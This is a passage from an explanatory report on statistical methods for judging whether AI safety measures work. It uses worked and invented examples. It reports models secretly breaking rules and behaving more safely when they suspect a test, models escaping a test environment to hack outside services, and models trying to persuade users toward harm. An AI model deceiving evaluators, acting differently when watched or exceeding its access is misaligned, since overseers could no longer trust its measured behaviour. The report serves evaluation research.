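Suppose a company introduces a filter for biology requests in the same week as a new model. It can estimate the new model's effect from customers who have the model but not the filter, but not from other developers' records. Hacking requests, which the filter doesn't cover, can help only if the new model changed behaviour by the same amount in both fields. There is reason to doubt this, since AISI found that safeguards on the same system differ widely between types of request.

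### Users who got a tool later

Users who are still waiting for a change are usually the best of these comparisons, because they have the same product on the same day. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used such a delay on the petition site Change.org in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. In late 2023 the site gave people in the United States, Great Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before people in Australia. Comparing the two groups cancels out any growth in the use of ordinary chatbots that all four countries shared.

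The tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, an increase of nearly half. It didn't make petitions more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to 1.3.

Corpus and colleagues took two precautions that would also be useful when evaluating a safety measure. They left out the 26 weeks before the full launch, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users, because nobody outside the company knew which users had it. They also estimated the effect of having access to the tool, not of using it, which avoids comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. The main weakness is that anything else that happened only in Australia during those eleven weeks would look like an effect of the tool. A second analysis that added New Zealand and India gave consistent results, so this probably didn't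 matter much.

An evaluator can also use several untreated groups to remove different trends. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares Reddit users who had AI companions with 13,383 users of general chatbots, 13,016 users of voice assistants and 10,055 people who used none of these. Subtracting the change among people who used none removes general shifts in mood on Reddit. Subtracting the change among chatbot users also removes the effects of using any chatbot, which comes closer to isolating the effect of companions.

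### Programmers who adopted AI one at a time

Economists use the term staggered adoption when people or organizations adopt something on different dates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* uses unusually detailed records of staggered adoption at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set staff a target of doubling their output within a year by using AI. Hao He and his co-authors followed 802 programmers for 28 months, until April 2026, and counted the pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) that each wrote per month. They measured productivity rather than safety, but they faced the same problem as an evaluator of a safety measure because the models were improving throughout.

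Output per active programmer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase to the mandate. The researchers instead looked at what happened when each programmer began to use AI.

They used the kind of fixed-effects regression described earlier, with the logarithm of monthly output as the outcome and a constant for each programmer and each month. The adoption variable equals 1 in months when the company's logs show the programmer used an AI coding tool. Of the 564 programmers with at least three active months, 451 adopted AI and 113 never did. The programmer constants are essential because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they had the tools.

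Output rose by about 12% when a programmer adopted AI and then kept rising with use. At the amount of use typical of April 2026, the total gain was 46%. The part from accumulated use is less certain, since productive programmers accumulate use faster.

### What a shared date can't show

The regression cannot isolate the mandate's own effect because the mandate reached everyone on the same day. A variable for the mandate would equal 0 for every programmer before June 2025 and 1 afterwards, and the month constants can reproduce that exactly. If a step for the mandate replaces the month constants, output appears to rise by about 10% at that date. But this estimate includes the effects of every other company-wide change after June 2025, and it becomes −5% once the regression also accounts for accumulated use.

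The researchers couldn't isolate the effects of three model releases either, as the placebo date mentioned earlier showed. These are the estimates, with the placebo from a separate regression:

| Step | Estimated change in output |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | −12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | −19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | +85% |
| Placebo (August 2025) | −21% |

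It is hard to believe that two new models made programmers less productive and the next nearly doubled their output. The steps more likely reflect the growing use of AI. Spending per programmer on one of the tools rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026.

The company's logs didn't record which model each programmer used. The researchers doubt that such records would have been enough, since programmers switched to new models over several months while also using AI more. Keeping some programmers on the old model for a while would have helped, because the company could have compared them with colleagues on the new one.

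### Comparing late adopters with early ones

Staggered adoption can also produce a misleading estimate when effects grow. Suppose two customers would each have 40 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks in each of 12 quarters without a safety measure. One adopts the measure after quarter 4 and the other after quarter 8. For both, the measure lowers the rate by 1 in the first quarter after adoption, by 2 in the next, and so on, as in version C. Its average effect over all the quarters with the measure is −3.8. A regression with customer constants, quarter constants and a single step for the measure gives −0.5.

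The error arises because, from quarter 9, the regression uses the early adopter as a comparison for the late one. The early adopter's rate is still falling by 1 a quarter because of the measure, and the quarter constants absorb that fall as if it were a trend common to both customers. Adding a third customer that never adopts the measure improves the estimate only to −2.5. With that customer included, the early adopter's last four quarters, when the measure works best, get no weight.

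Newer methods compare each adopter only with those that haven't yet adopted. In the example with three customers, this gives the right effect in every quarter. The researchers applied two such methods to the programmers, and both gave lower estimates than the ordinary regressions:

| Method | Average change in output after adoption |
|---|---|
| Programmer constants and a step for the mandate | 42% |
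| Programmer and month constants | 22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna (compares only with those yet to adopt) | 18% |
| Borusyak imputation (compares only with those yet to adopt) | 14% |

Neither of the last two estimates is significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate the effect, because output rose steeply across the company in early 2026 and the methods treat that rise as a time trend rather than an effect of AI. That would be a mistake only if AI had also raised the output of the programmers in the comparison group.

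Of the 113 programmers whom the logs classed as never adopting AI, 36 had submitted work that the company labelled as written by AI, which suggests that the logs missed some use. Counting these 36 as adopters, and moving some other adoption dates earlier, raised the estimate from 42% to 51%. But if hidden use of AI explains only a little of the company-wide rise, the lower estimates are more credible.

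### Untreated pages on the same website

Even a much simpler comparison can remove a lot of false credit. Website owners who try to attract visitors from ChatGPT often report enormous growth, but ChatGPT's own growth also brings more visitors to sites that do nothing to attract them. In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied the website of their own company, Glasp. In January 2026, Glasp began to rewrite and reorganize its pages of questions and answers about YouTube videos so that ChatGPT would send them more visitors, but left the rest of the site alone.

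| Visits from ChatGPT (January 2026 = 100 in each group) | July 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated pages | 47 | 31 | 100 | 610 |
| Untreated pages | 227 | 77 | 100 | 349 |
| Treated visits divided by untreated visits (actual numbers) | 0.95 | 1.91 | 4.67 | 8.16 |

Between January and May, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold across the whole site, 6.1-fold on treated pages and 3.5-fold on untreated pages. Visits to treated pages therefore grew by 1.75 times as much as visits to untreated pages, but this ratio isn't a good estimate of the effect either. Glasp had already begun making changes in January, so the calculation misses any immediate jump. The ratio of treated to untreated visits had also been rising by 2.7% a week in the second half of 2025. At that pace, it would have grown about 1.6-fold between January and May even if Glasp had changed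 nothing.

Watanabe and Nakayashiki therefore fitted an interrupted time series to the logarithm of the weekly ratio, which accounts for the earlier trend. They estimated a 1.82-fold jump at the start of January (95% interval 1.31 to 2.54). The ratio removes ChatGPT's growth only if that growth multiplies visits to both groups of pages by the same factor. The 2025 data give little support for this assumption, because visits to the untreated pages fell by two-thirds between July and December, while visits to the pages that Glasp later changed fell by one-third.

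They also estimated a jump at each possible placebo date in that half-year. At least one placebo jump was larger than the real one, and the p-value was 0.16. They describe the effect as suggestive, which seems right. The comparison is much stronger evidence that raw growth is misleading, because even the untreated pages grew 3.5-fold.

### When the measure affects the untreated group

All these comparisons assume that the measure does not affect the untreated group, which may not hold because AI developers often copy one another. In version A, the untreated customers' average fell by 18, which gave the true effect of −6. If the untreated group were instead another developer that copied enough of the measure to get half its benefit, its average would fall by 21, and the estimated effect would be only −3. If every competitor adopted a safety technique at once, the comparison would show no effect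 even if the technique worked.

Attackers can create the opposite bias by moving to a less protected developer. Suppose a filter reduces incidents at one developer by 6 per 1,000 tasks, but 4 of those 6 move to a competitor of the same size. Because the competitor's rate rises by 4, the comparison gives an effect of −10 per 1,000 tasks, although the filter prevented only 2 incidents.

Both biases can occur within one company. Training a model to refuse biology requests may make it refuse more hacking requests, and users may rephrase a blocked request to fit a permitted category. At Glasp, the changes may have made ChatGPT more likely to link to the whole site, in which case the estimate of 1.82 is too low. The treated pages may also have taken visitors from the untreated ones, which would make the estimate too high.

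Measuring how much people move between groups is more useful than looking for a perfectly isolated group, which may not exist. If incidents rise at a competitor just after the filter starts, especially the kind it blocks, the evaluator should report the two developers' combined total as well as the difference between them.

### Adopting because something went wrong

Developers often introduce a safety measure after an unusually bad period. The results in that period were probably due partly to bad luck, so the next period would usually be better even without the measure.

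Suppose many companies each have an underlying rate of 40 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks, with random quarterly noise whose standard deviation is 5. Every company that records more than 45 in one quarter adopts a measure that does nothing. These companies average 47.6 in that quarter and return to 40 on average in the next, an apparent improvement of 7.6. The companies that don't adopt the measure average 38.6 in the first quarter because of good luck, and they also return to 40 on average. Difference-in-differences therefore gives an effect of −9.1, which is further from the true effect of zero than the before-and-after estimate.

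A related mistake can occur when an evaluator infers the date of adoption from the outcome itself. One study of scientific papers took the first month in which software flagged a researcher's abstract as AI-written as the month when that researcher adopted AI. A researcher who submits n papers in a month, each with probability p of a flag, has a probability of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of getting at least one. The apparent month of adoption is therefore usually a productive one. The months before it contain no flagged papers, so they tend to be less productive than average, and output appears to rise after adoption even if AI had no effect.

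Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, reconstructed the original study and found an average increase of 0.36 on the log scale. When they replaced the AI detector with flags unrelated to AI, flagging common words such as "data" gave 0.37 and flagging papers at random gave 0.30. The original detector gave 0.11 in a period before ChatGPT existed. They argue that this method can't demonstrate an effect of AI on researchers, but they don't claim that there is none.

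Tool logs, like those in the study of programmers, avoid this problem because they record adoption separately from output. But they don't help if people adopt the tool because they had a bad quarter. An evaluator who suspects this should leave out that quarter and use earlier ones as the baseline.

### Mixing developers to match a different pace

Developers also improve at different rates. If the untreated group in version A had been getting safer by 2 a quarter instead of 3, its average would have fallen by 12, and the measure's estimated effect would be −12, twice the true effect.

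A comparison group can be suitable even if its past trend differs from the treated group's. Cornwall and Wentland (2025) show in *It's About Time (Series)* that two groups with the same underlying trend can look different when part of each period's outcome carries over into the next, as pollution did in Mexico City. They recommend including the previous period's outcome in the regression. When they did this for a study of easier home-equity borrowing in Texas, about half of the estimated effect on the share of people in the labour force was carry-over.

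If no single developer is a good match, the evaluator can combine several. A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated groups, with weights chosen so that it follows the treated group's past as closely as possible. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In this invented example, developer R introduces a safety measure before quarter 4, and developers P and Q don't:

| Unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
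|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Developer Q | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.7 × P + 0.3 × Q | 56 | 49 | 42 | 35 |
| Developer R | 56 | 49 | 42 | 29 |

The weighted average matches R exactly for three quarters, so the estimated effect is 29 − 35 = −6. Difference-in-differences between quarters 3 and 4 would give −3 with P as the comparison and −13 with Q.

This works only if P and Q continue as before, and AI developers' irregular releases make that unlikely. If Q releases a better model in quarter 4 and its rate drops to 50, the weighted average falls to 29 and the measure appears to have no effect. This can happen even if the past match was close. *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* (2026) warns of false matches when each group mainly follows its own trend, and *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) rejects the common practice of choosing between versions of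 the method by how close a match they produce.

A developer that is ahead of all the others is even harder to match. If its models take 20 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks and its rivals' models take between 30 and 70, no weighted average of the rivals' rates can equal 20. Some versions of the method allow a constant gap between the developer's rate and the weighted average, but that doesn't help if the leader is also improving faster.

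### A synthetic control for deepfakes

A comparison can also use types of content that a law doesn't cover. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied whether sexual deepfakes then became rarer on three other sites. They compared each site's deepfake sections with a weighted mix of its sections for other pornography.

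Posting increased instead. Over the following 23 weeks, the deepfake section of one site had 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, and a request board on 4chan had about 3,300 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown mostly moved the activity elsewhere. This had happened before, when MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

Users moving between sites are a plausible explanation for the increase, but the comparison with other sections can't rule out better AI. It controls for growth in each site's traffic but not for improvements in image generators, which make deepfakes easier to produce and affect ordinary pornography much less. On the third site, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose significantly above their synthetic control while posts with the older tag "Fakes" didn't, as one would expect if better generators were part of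 the cause. In addition, the increase on the site with 737 extra posts began in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote.

To judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, researchers repeat the calculation for each untreated group as if it had received the intervention. They then rank the real case among these placebo cases by how much worse the match became after the intervention. With J untreated groups, the smallest possible p-value is

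1 / (J + 1)

The 4chan board ranked first, but only nine untreated boards were suitable for the test, so its p-value was 0.10. Most studies have a few dozen untreated groups, according to *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024), which is enough for the usual 5% level. A study comparing one leading AI developer with five others could not get a p-value below 0.17, however large the effect. It would need 19 untreated developers to reach 0.05, and there are rarely, if ever, that many comparable developers without a given safety measure.

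## What does testing one model with and without the measure settle?

A developer can create an untreated comparison by running its own model twice on the same tasks in the same week, once with the safety measure and once without, so it doesn't need to find 19 similar rivals. This is a paired test, which researchers also call an ablation when they remove one part of a working system to see what it does.

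Suppose the number of unsafe actions depends on the model, the conditions of the test and the measure:

unsafe actions = part due to the model + part due to the test, graders and date + d × measure + error

The first two terms are the same in both runs, so subtracting one run from the other leaves only d and some noise. The evaluator therefore doesn't need a trend line or a capability index. In quarter 7 of the invented example, the company in version A would count 42 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks without the measure and 36 with it. In version B, it would count 48 without the measure and 30 with it.

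A paired test can also show whether the measure or better models made unsafe actions fall in version C, which the company's records don't show. The company could have also run each quarter's agents with the measure switched off. The gap between the two runs would then have grown from 1 to 6 if the measure caused the fall, and stayed at zero if better models did.

Using the same tasks for both runs also reduces noise. Suppose 40 of 1,000 tasks end in an unsafe action without the measure and 34 do with it. If each run used a different random set of tasks, the difference of 6 would have a standard error of 8.4. With the same tasks, noise comes only from tasks whose outcome changes. If 8 tasks become safe and 2 become unsafe, the standard error is about √(8 + 2) = 3.2, so the company needs about a seventh as many tasks for the same precision.

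### What differs between the two runs

Developers can make this kind of comparison in several ways, and some isolate the measure better than others.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What may differ besides the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off an external safeguard, such as a filter | The model, tasks and graders | Very little |
| Training two copies that differ in one ingredient | The design and the rest of the training | Chance differences between training runs |
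| Testing a model before and after one stage of training | All earlier training | Everything else that stage changed |
| Switching the measure on for randomly chosen users | The model, the dates and real conditions of use | Chance differences between users, and contact between them |

To test safety training, the developer needs a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before that training, or a second copy trained without it. Using the checkpoint takes much less compute, but any effect of that training stage would then be attributed to the safety data, even if the extra training itself had made the model more cautious about all requests. The developer could check for this by training another copy from the same checkpoint for equally long on neutral data.

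Two safety measures are comparable only if they start from the same model. According to *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), researchers often ignore this when they repair models whose refusals have weakened during later training. They typically test each repair on its own damaged checkpoint, with its own grader and baselines. If one repair cuts harmful answers by 20 points and another by 30, the second model may have had more to repair. Seth and colleagues built a software library that scores different repairs with the same benchmarks, graders and settings. Most of them work for the company Lexsi Labs, and they have an interest in promoting the library, but the problem it addresses is real.

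### When training changes how a model sees the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published a comparison of this kind. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, before and after training intended to prevent scheming. Each model served as its own control, so progress between releases can't explain the change in how often it took these actions.

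But the training may also have changed how often the models recognized that they were being tested. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model takes covert actions in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. Before training it suspects a test in 20% of runs, so its overall rate is 8.4%. After training it suspects a test in 60% of runs, and the overall rate drops to 5.2%. The measured rate has fallen by more than a third, even though the model behaves as it did before both when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. In ordinary use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate would still be close to 10%.

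The evaluator can't solve this by comparing only the runs in which the model never mentions a test, because the training changed which runs those are. Awareness of being tested is therefore a post-treatment variable, as capability is when a measure weakens the model.

The researchers instead changed the awareness directly, by adding statements about being tested to the model's written reasoning or removing them, and measured covert actions again. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the rate of covert actions changed. This is good evidence that awareness affected the results, so the plain before-and-after difference may not carry over to ordinary use.

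Later findings make the check harder to interpret. According to the same review, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing such statements had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that knowledge about tests picked up in training may make models behave more safely, even if they never mention it. Deleting a sentence about being tested may therefore leave much of the model's awareness in place.

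### Changing only when safety training begins

A developer that trains its own models can avoid many of these problems by planning the comparison in advance. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using small models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They trained one model on safe text throughout. For three others, they added safety data to the safe text after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training. The safety data was made from harmful text and included passages rewritten to explain the dangers, examples of refusals, and tags that marked harmful content.

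They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, both with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, which discards a continuation if the model is likely to produce the harmful-content tag next.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
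| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Attacks optimized against each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The models had the same design and the same later training, so general progress in AI can't explain these results. But a model that started the safety data later also saw less of it, because the phase that included safety data lasted 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens.

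Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that the models with more safety data weren't consistently safer. That rules out the simplest alternative, that more safety data is always better. But an intermediate amount could still be best, if less has too little effect and more interferes with other learning. In all four models, the amount is 600 billion tokens multiplied by the share of training left when the safety data starts, so no analysis of the results could separate amount from timing. The researchers could separate them by giving each model the same amount of safety data at different times, for example from 0% to 40% of training in one model and from 60% to 100% in another.

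The results also don't show how much two models trained the same way would differ by chance. The error bands for ordinary sampling come from five random seeds, but SafeBeam's results have no error bands because it is deterministic. This suggests the seeds varied only the sampling of answers and each recipe was trained once. The large differences are probably real, but a small gap between 20% and 60% might not appear in a second set of models.

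### Three versions of Gemini in twelve weeks

Outsiders usually can't train a second copy of a commercial model, so they compare the versions the developer releases. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. They told each model to persuade a simulated user, and another AI model judged whether its reply attempted to do so. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while they worked on the test, which let them compare the versions of 25 March, 6 May and 17 June 2025.

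The May version very often tried to persuade users to do extreme things, and Kowal and colleagues reported this to Google. In the June version, the rate of attempts was about 50 percentage points lower for both physical violence and sexual assault of minors. They attribute this drop partly to their work.

The close dates make some other explanations unlikely. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 index points a year, the best models would have gained about 3 points in these twelve weeks. A change of grader probably wouldn't explain the result either. When five AI graders judged the same GPT-4o conversations on harmful topics, they found attempts in 56% to 65% of them. With a different model playing the user, the range was 57% to 74%.

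Even so, Google may have changed the training data, the safety training and the model's general abilities at once in the new version, and it may have planned some of these changes before it heard from the researchers. The researchers had also reported the problem after an unusually bad result, so some improvement was likely anyway.

Other developers can't serve as an untreated group, because Kowal and colleagues had also sent their findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. In preliminary tests, the newly released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made almost no attempts on these topics. The reports may have worked at all three companies, or all three may have already been strengthening these safeguards. Google could settle this for its own model by testing two copies of the June version, one with the fix and one without.

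In a cleaner comparison from the same study, GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated user on 59 of 100 harmful topics, but refused every time the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts. The model and topics were the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers put the request.

### Patients who joined the trial earlier

Medical researchers have studied what to do when only part of the comparison group comes from the same period as the treated group. In a platform trial, several drugs share one control group, and new drugs can join while the trial is running. For a drug that joins late, the control patients who entered the trial while it was available are concurrent controls, and those who entered earlier are non-concurrent controls. Including the non-concurrent controls would make the estimate of the drug's effect more precise, but standard care or the kind of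 patient may have changed since they entered.

A developer that tests safeguards one after another has the same problem. Suppose it runs one unchanged model in spring and autumn, but switches to a stricter grader in between:

| Unsafe actions recorded per 1,000 tasks (invented) | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 40 | 50 |
| Safeguard 1 | 34 | 44 |
| Safeguard 2 | Not tested | 42 |

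The autumn results give the correct effect of safeguard 2, which is 42 − 50 = −8 unsafe actions. If the developer reused the spring score as the baseline, the safeguard would appear to add 2 unsafe actions. Averaging the two baselines would give an effect of −3.

Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analyse a method that uses the spring data without this bias. It fits a regression with a constant for each treatment and each period, which amounts to estimating the autumn baseline as

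(1 − w) × autumn baseline + w × (spring baseline + change in safeguard 1)

The second part updates the old baseline by adding the change under safeguard 1. If all four groups (baseline and safeguard 1, each in spring and autumn) are the same size, w is 1/4. The estimate is then 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × (40 + 10) = 50, so the effect of safeguard 2 is again −8. The variance of the estimated baseline is 25% lower than with the autumn baseline alone.

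This works for any shape of trend, but only if the trend affects both groups equally. Suppose the stricter grader mainly catches actions that safeguard 1 prevents, so safeguard 1's score rises only from 34 to 38. The estimated baseline becomes 48.5 and the estimated effect of safeguard 2 becomes −6.5. In simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues, trends that differed between groups could raise the false positive rate from the intended 2.5% to above 10%. The trends must also be equal on the scale the regression uses, as in the choice between levels and logs for divorce rates.

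The evaluator could let safeguard 1 have its own trend, but then the old baseline gets no weight and the estimate is the same as with the autumn data alone. Any gain in precision comes from assuming the trends are equal. Bofill Roig and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who uses non-concurrent controls also report the result without them.

Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*, tested such methods on real data from a trial of two doses of a drug for a rare brain disease. They pretended that the higher dose had joined the trial on 1 June 2018 and used symptom scores from before treatment as the outcome, so the true effect was zero. Patients who entered later had milder symptoms.

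| Method | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All placebo patients, no adjustment | −1.70 | 1.77 |
| Concurrent placebo patients only | −0.41 | 2.03 |
| All patients, a constant for each period | −0.01 | 1.90 |
| All patients, a smooth curve over time | 0.18 | 1.89 |

Pooling all the placebo patients made the higher dose look helpful before anyone had taken it. But the standard errors are too large to rank the other three methods on this evidence, and the near-perfect −0.01 is partly due to luck.

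Their simulations are more informative. Fitting a separate constant for each period kept false positives at the intended rate under every shape of trend they tried, as long as all groups shared the trend. Fitting a smooth curve worked when the trend was smooth but gave too many false positives when it jumped. New graders and new models usually cause jumps, so period constants are the safer choice for AI.

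### Running the old model again

A developer can rerun a stored model at any time, whereas doctors can't recruit the patients of 2017 again in 2019. Suppose a model scored 40 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks last year and its successor scores 45 on this year's test. If the old model scores 50 on this year's test, the successor is safer, and comparing it with the old score was misleading because the test had become stricter.

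Old scores are also usually worse evidence than non-concurrent controls, which at least come from the same trial and follow the same procedures. A published score may come from another team that used different instructions and a different grader. Graders in the persuasion study differed enough that identical behaviour could score 65% one year and 56% the next if the grader changed.

If the old model is no longer available, the evaluator can run another model from the same period and use its change in score as a correction. Like the platform trials, this assumes that the new test would have changed both models' scores equally. Google had withdrawn the earlier Gemini versions, so Kowal and colleagues ran the June version on an older set of topics for which they already had results, and found that the choice of topic set made a negligible difference.

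Running both models today still doesn't separate the measure's effect from the effects of other differences between them. To do that, the evaluator needs to run each model with and without the measure.

### Safeguards that overlap

A paired test gives the effect of a measure alongside whatever other safeguards are in use. The same measure may do much more or much less in another system. In this invented example, a filter and an approval rule stop many of the same actions:

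| Unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| No approval rule | 40 | 20 |
| Approval rule | 24 | 18 |

If the developer starts with both safeguards and switches off only the filter, unsafe actions rise by 6. If it switches off only the approval rule, they rise by 2. Each safeguard looks minor because the other prevents many of the same unsafe actions, but switching off both raises unsafe actions by 22.

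The developer needs to test all four combinations to see this. Five safeguards would give 32 combinations, so the developer may have to test only those it might use.

Sam and colleagues' results show an interaction of this kind, because the best time to introduce safety data depended on whether the model used SafeBeam. Later training can also change the answer. Seth and colleagues cite several studies in which training on harmless material, such as medical or legal text, weakened a model's refusals. A measure that works when the developer tests it may therefore work less well after a customer adapts the model.

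### Choosing users at random

Laboratory tests leave out what people do in response to a measure. Attackers look for ways around a new filter, and employees who trust a new approval rule may give the agents wider permissions. A developer can observe some of these responses by switching the measure on for a random half of its users.

The programmers who adopted AI early were already more productive than their colleagues. Random assignment prevents this kind of selection bias, because any pre-existing differences between the groups are due to chance.

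The price is a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 34 unsafe tasks per 1,000, at the usual 5% level, the developer needs about 15,500 independent tasks in each group. Tasks from one user tend to be similar, so the real number is higher. If each user runs 50 tasks and the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

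That makes about 53,500 tasks, or 1,070 users, in each group. Assigning individual tasks at random would require fewer tasks, but the same person would then do some tasks with the measure and some without it, and habits learned in one condition would affect the other.

Randomization also can't stop users from influencing each other. A blocked attacker may open a second account, which could land in the group without the filter. The comparison would then exaggerate the filter's benefit, as it does when attackers move to a competitor. A small trial could also mislead because attackers may not bother to defeat a filter until everyone has it.

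A short trial can also miss effects that appear later. If Mexico City had tried its driving ban for only a month, it would have found cleaner air and missed the later rise in pollution. A developer that doesn't want to leave half its users unprotected for long can give everyone the measure in a random order, but the comparison ends when the last users receive it.

### Does the effect last as models improve?

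A paired test on one model measures the effect on that model. A more capable successor might follow an approval rule more reliably or find a way around it. The developer can find out by repeating the test on each generation.

In the next example, a new model arrives every six months and gains 7 index points each time:

| Unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks (invented) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
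|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 130 | 137 | 144 | 151 |
| No measure | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| With the filter | 42 | 35 | 28 | 21 |
| With the approval rule | 42 | 38 | 34 | 30 |
| Effect of the filter | −18 | −15 | −12 | −9 |
| Effect of the approval rule | −18 | −12 | −6 | 0 |

By model 4, the approval rule has no effect on unsafe actions, but a company can learn this only by also running the model without the rule. A company that always used the rule would see unsafe actions fall from 42 to 30 and might think it was working better than ever.

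The filter's effect has also halved, but for a different reason. It still prevents 30% of unsafe actions in every generation, but there are fewer to prevent. The developer should therefore look at the effect as both a number and a percentage.

To estimate how the effect changes, the evaluator can combine the paired tests in one regression:

unsafe actions of model i = constant for model i + measure × (d₀ + d₁ × capability of model i) + error

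The constant removes differences in safety between models that exist regardless of the measure. If capability is counted in index points above model 1, d₀ is the measure's effect on model 1, and d₁ is the change in that effect with each additional point. d₀ is −18 for both measures, while d₁ is 0.43 for the filter and 0.86 for the approval rule.

The slope d₁ doesn't prove that capability caused the change, because later models also differ in their safety training. Testing large and small models from the same generation would help isolate the effect of capability, since their capability differs more than their date and training methods do.

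Developers may also want to predict the effect on a new model without testing it. *TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for randomized trials, whose results strictly apply only to the time of the trial. If a company tested treatment A against B in January and wants the effect in July, it can use another pair, C and D, that it tested in both months. If the difference between C and D halved, the method assumes the difference between A and B did too. A second method uses the change in the average outcome of a single group, such as the controls.

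Parikh and colleagues tested both methods on an archive of more than 32,000 experiments with news headlines. The single-group method was much more precise but systematically biased, and the method based on repeated trials followed the true effects more closely.

Both methods assume that all the treatments' effects change over time in the same proportion, which may not hold for safety measures. Suppose the company had tested the approval rule only on model 1. The filter's effect halved between models 1 and 4, and so did the rate with no measure. Either method would therefore predict an effect of −9 for the approval rule on model 4, when the true effect is zero.

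Extending the line for the same measure avoids that assumption, but the predictions soon become imprecise. If each paired test in the table has a standard error of 3, the filter's predicted effect on a fifth model, with an index score of 158, is −6 with a standard error of 3.7. The 95% interval runs from −13 to 1, so the filter might have no effect. Testing the fifth model directly would give a standard error of 3, without assuming that the effect keeps changing linearly.

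## Could we tell whether a pause slowed capability growth?

Earlier sections treated capability growth as something to remove from a comparison, but when a developer pauses training, capability is itself an outcome. Adjusting for it would remove the effect the evaluator is trying to measure. The evaluator can still control for the date by forecasting capability without the pause, but the forecast has to be very accurate because a short pause reduces progress only slightly.

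In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the pause on 18 August, after the company's models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. The pause could have achieved both without slowing capability growth, but anyone who hopes that pauses will give us more time needs to know whether it slowed growth.

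### Half a point on the index

At Epoch AI's rate of 14 index points a year, a complete halt at every developer for two weeks would cost

14 × 2/52 = 0.54 points

Epoch AI's revisions can be larger than that. It once scored Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, but its data of 1 September 2026 lists it at 153.06. The difference of 0.93 points corresponds to more than three weeks of progress, although the model hadn't changed.

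New records are also hard to predict. For a record-setting model released on 3 September 2026, Epoch AI's trend gives a score of 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. That interval is 8.8 points wide, equal to more than seven months of progress, while a two-week halt would lower it by half a point.

More records would help, but only slowly. The 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 lie around the fitted line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and a new record came every 53 days on average. If the trend stayed straight and the errors were independent, an evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a halt at the usual 5% level would need this much data, half from before the halt and half from after it:

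| Complete halt at every developer | Index points lost | Records needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.5 | About 580 | 85 years |
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | About 67 | 10 years |
| 3 months | 3.5 | About 16 | 2.3 years |

### One company's partial pause

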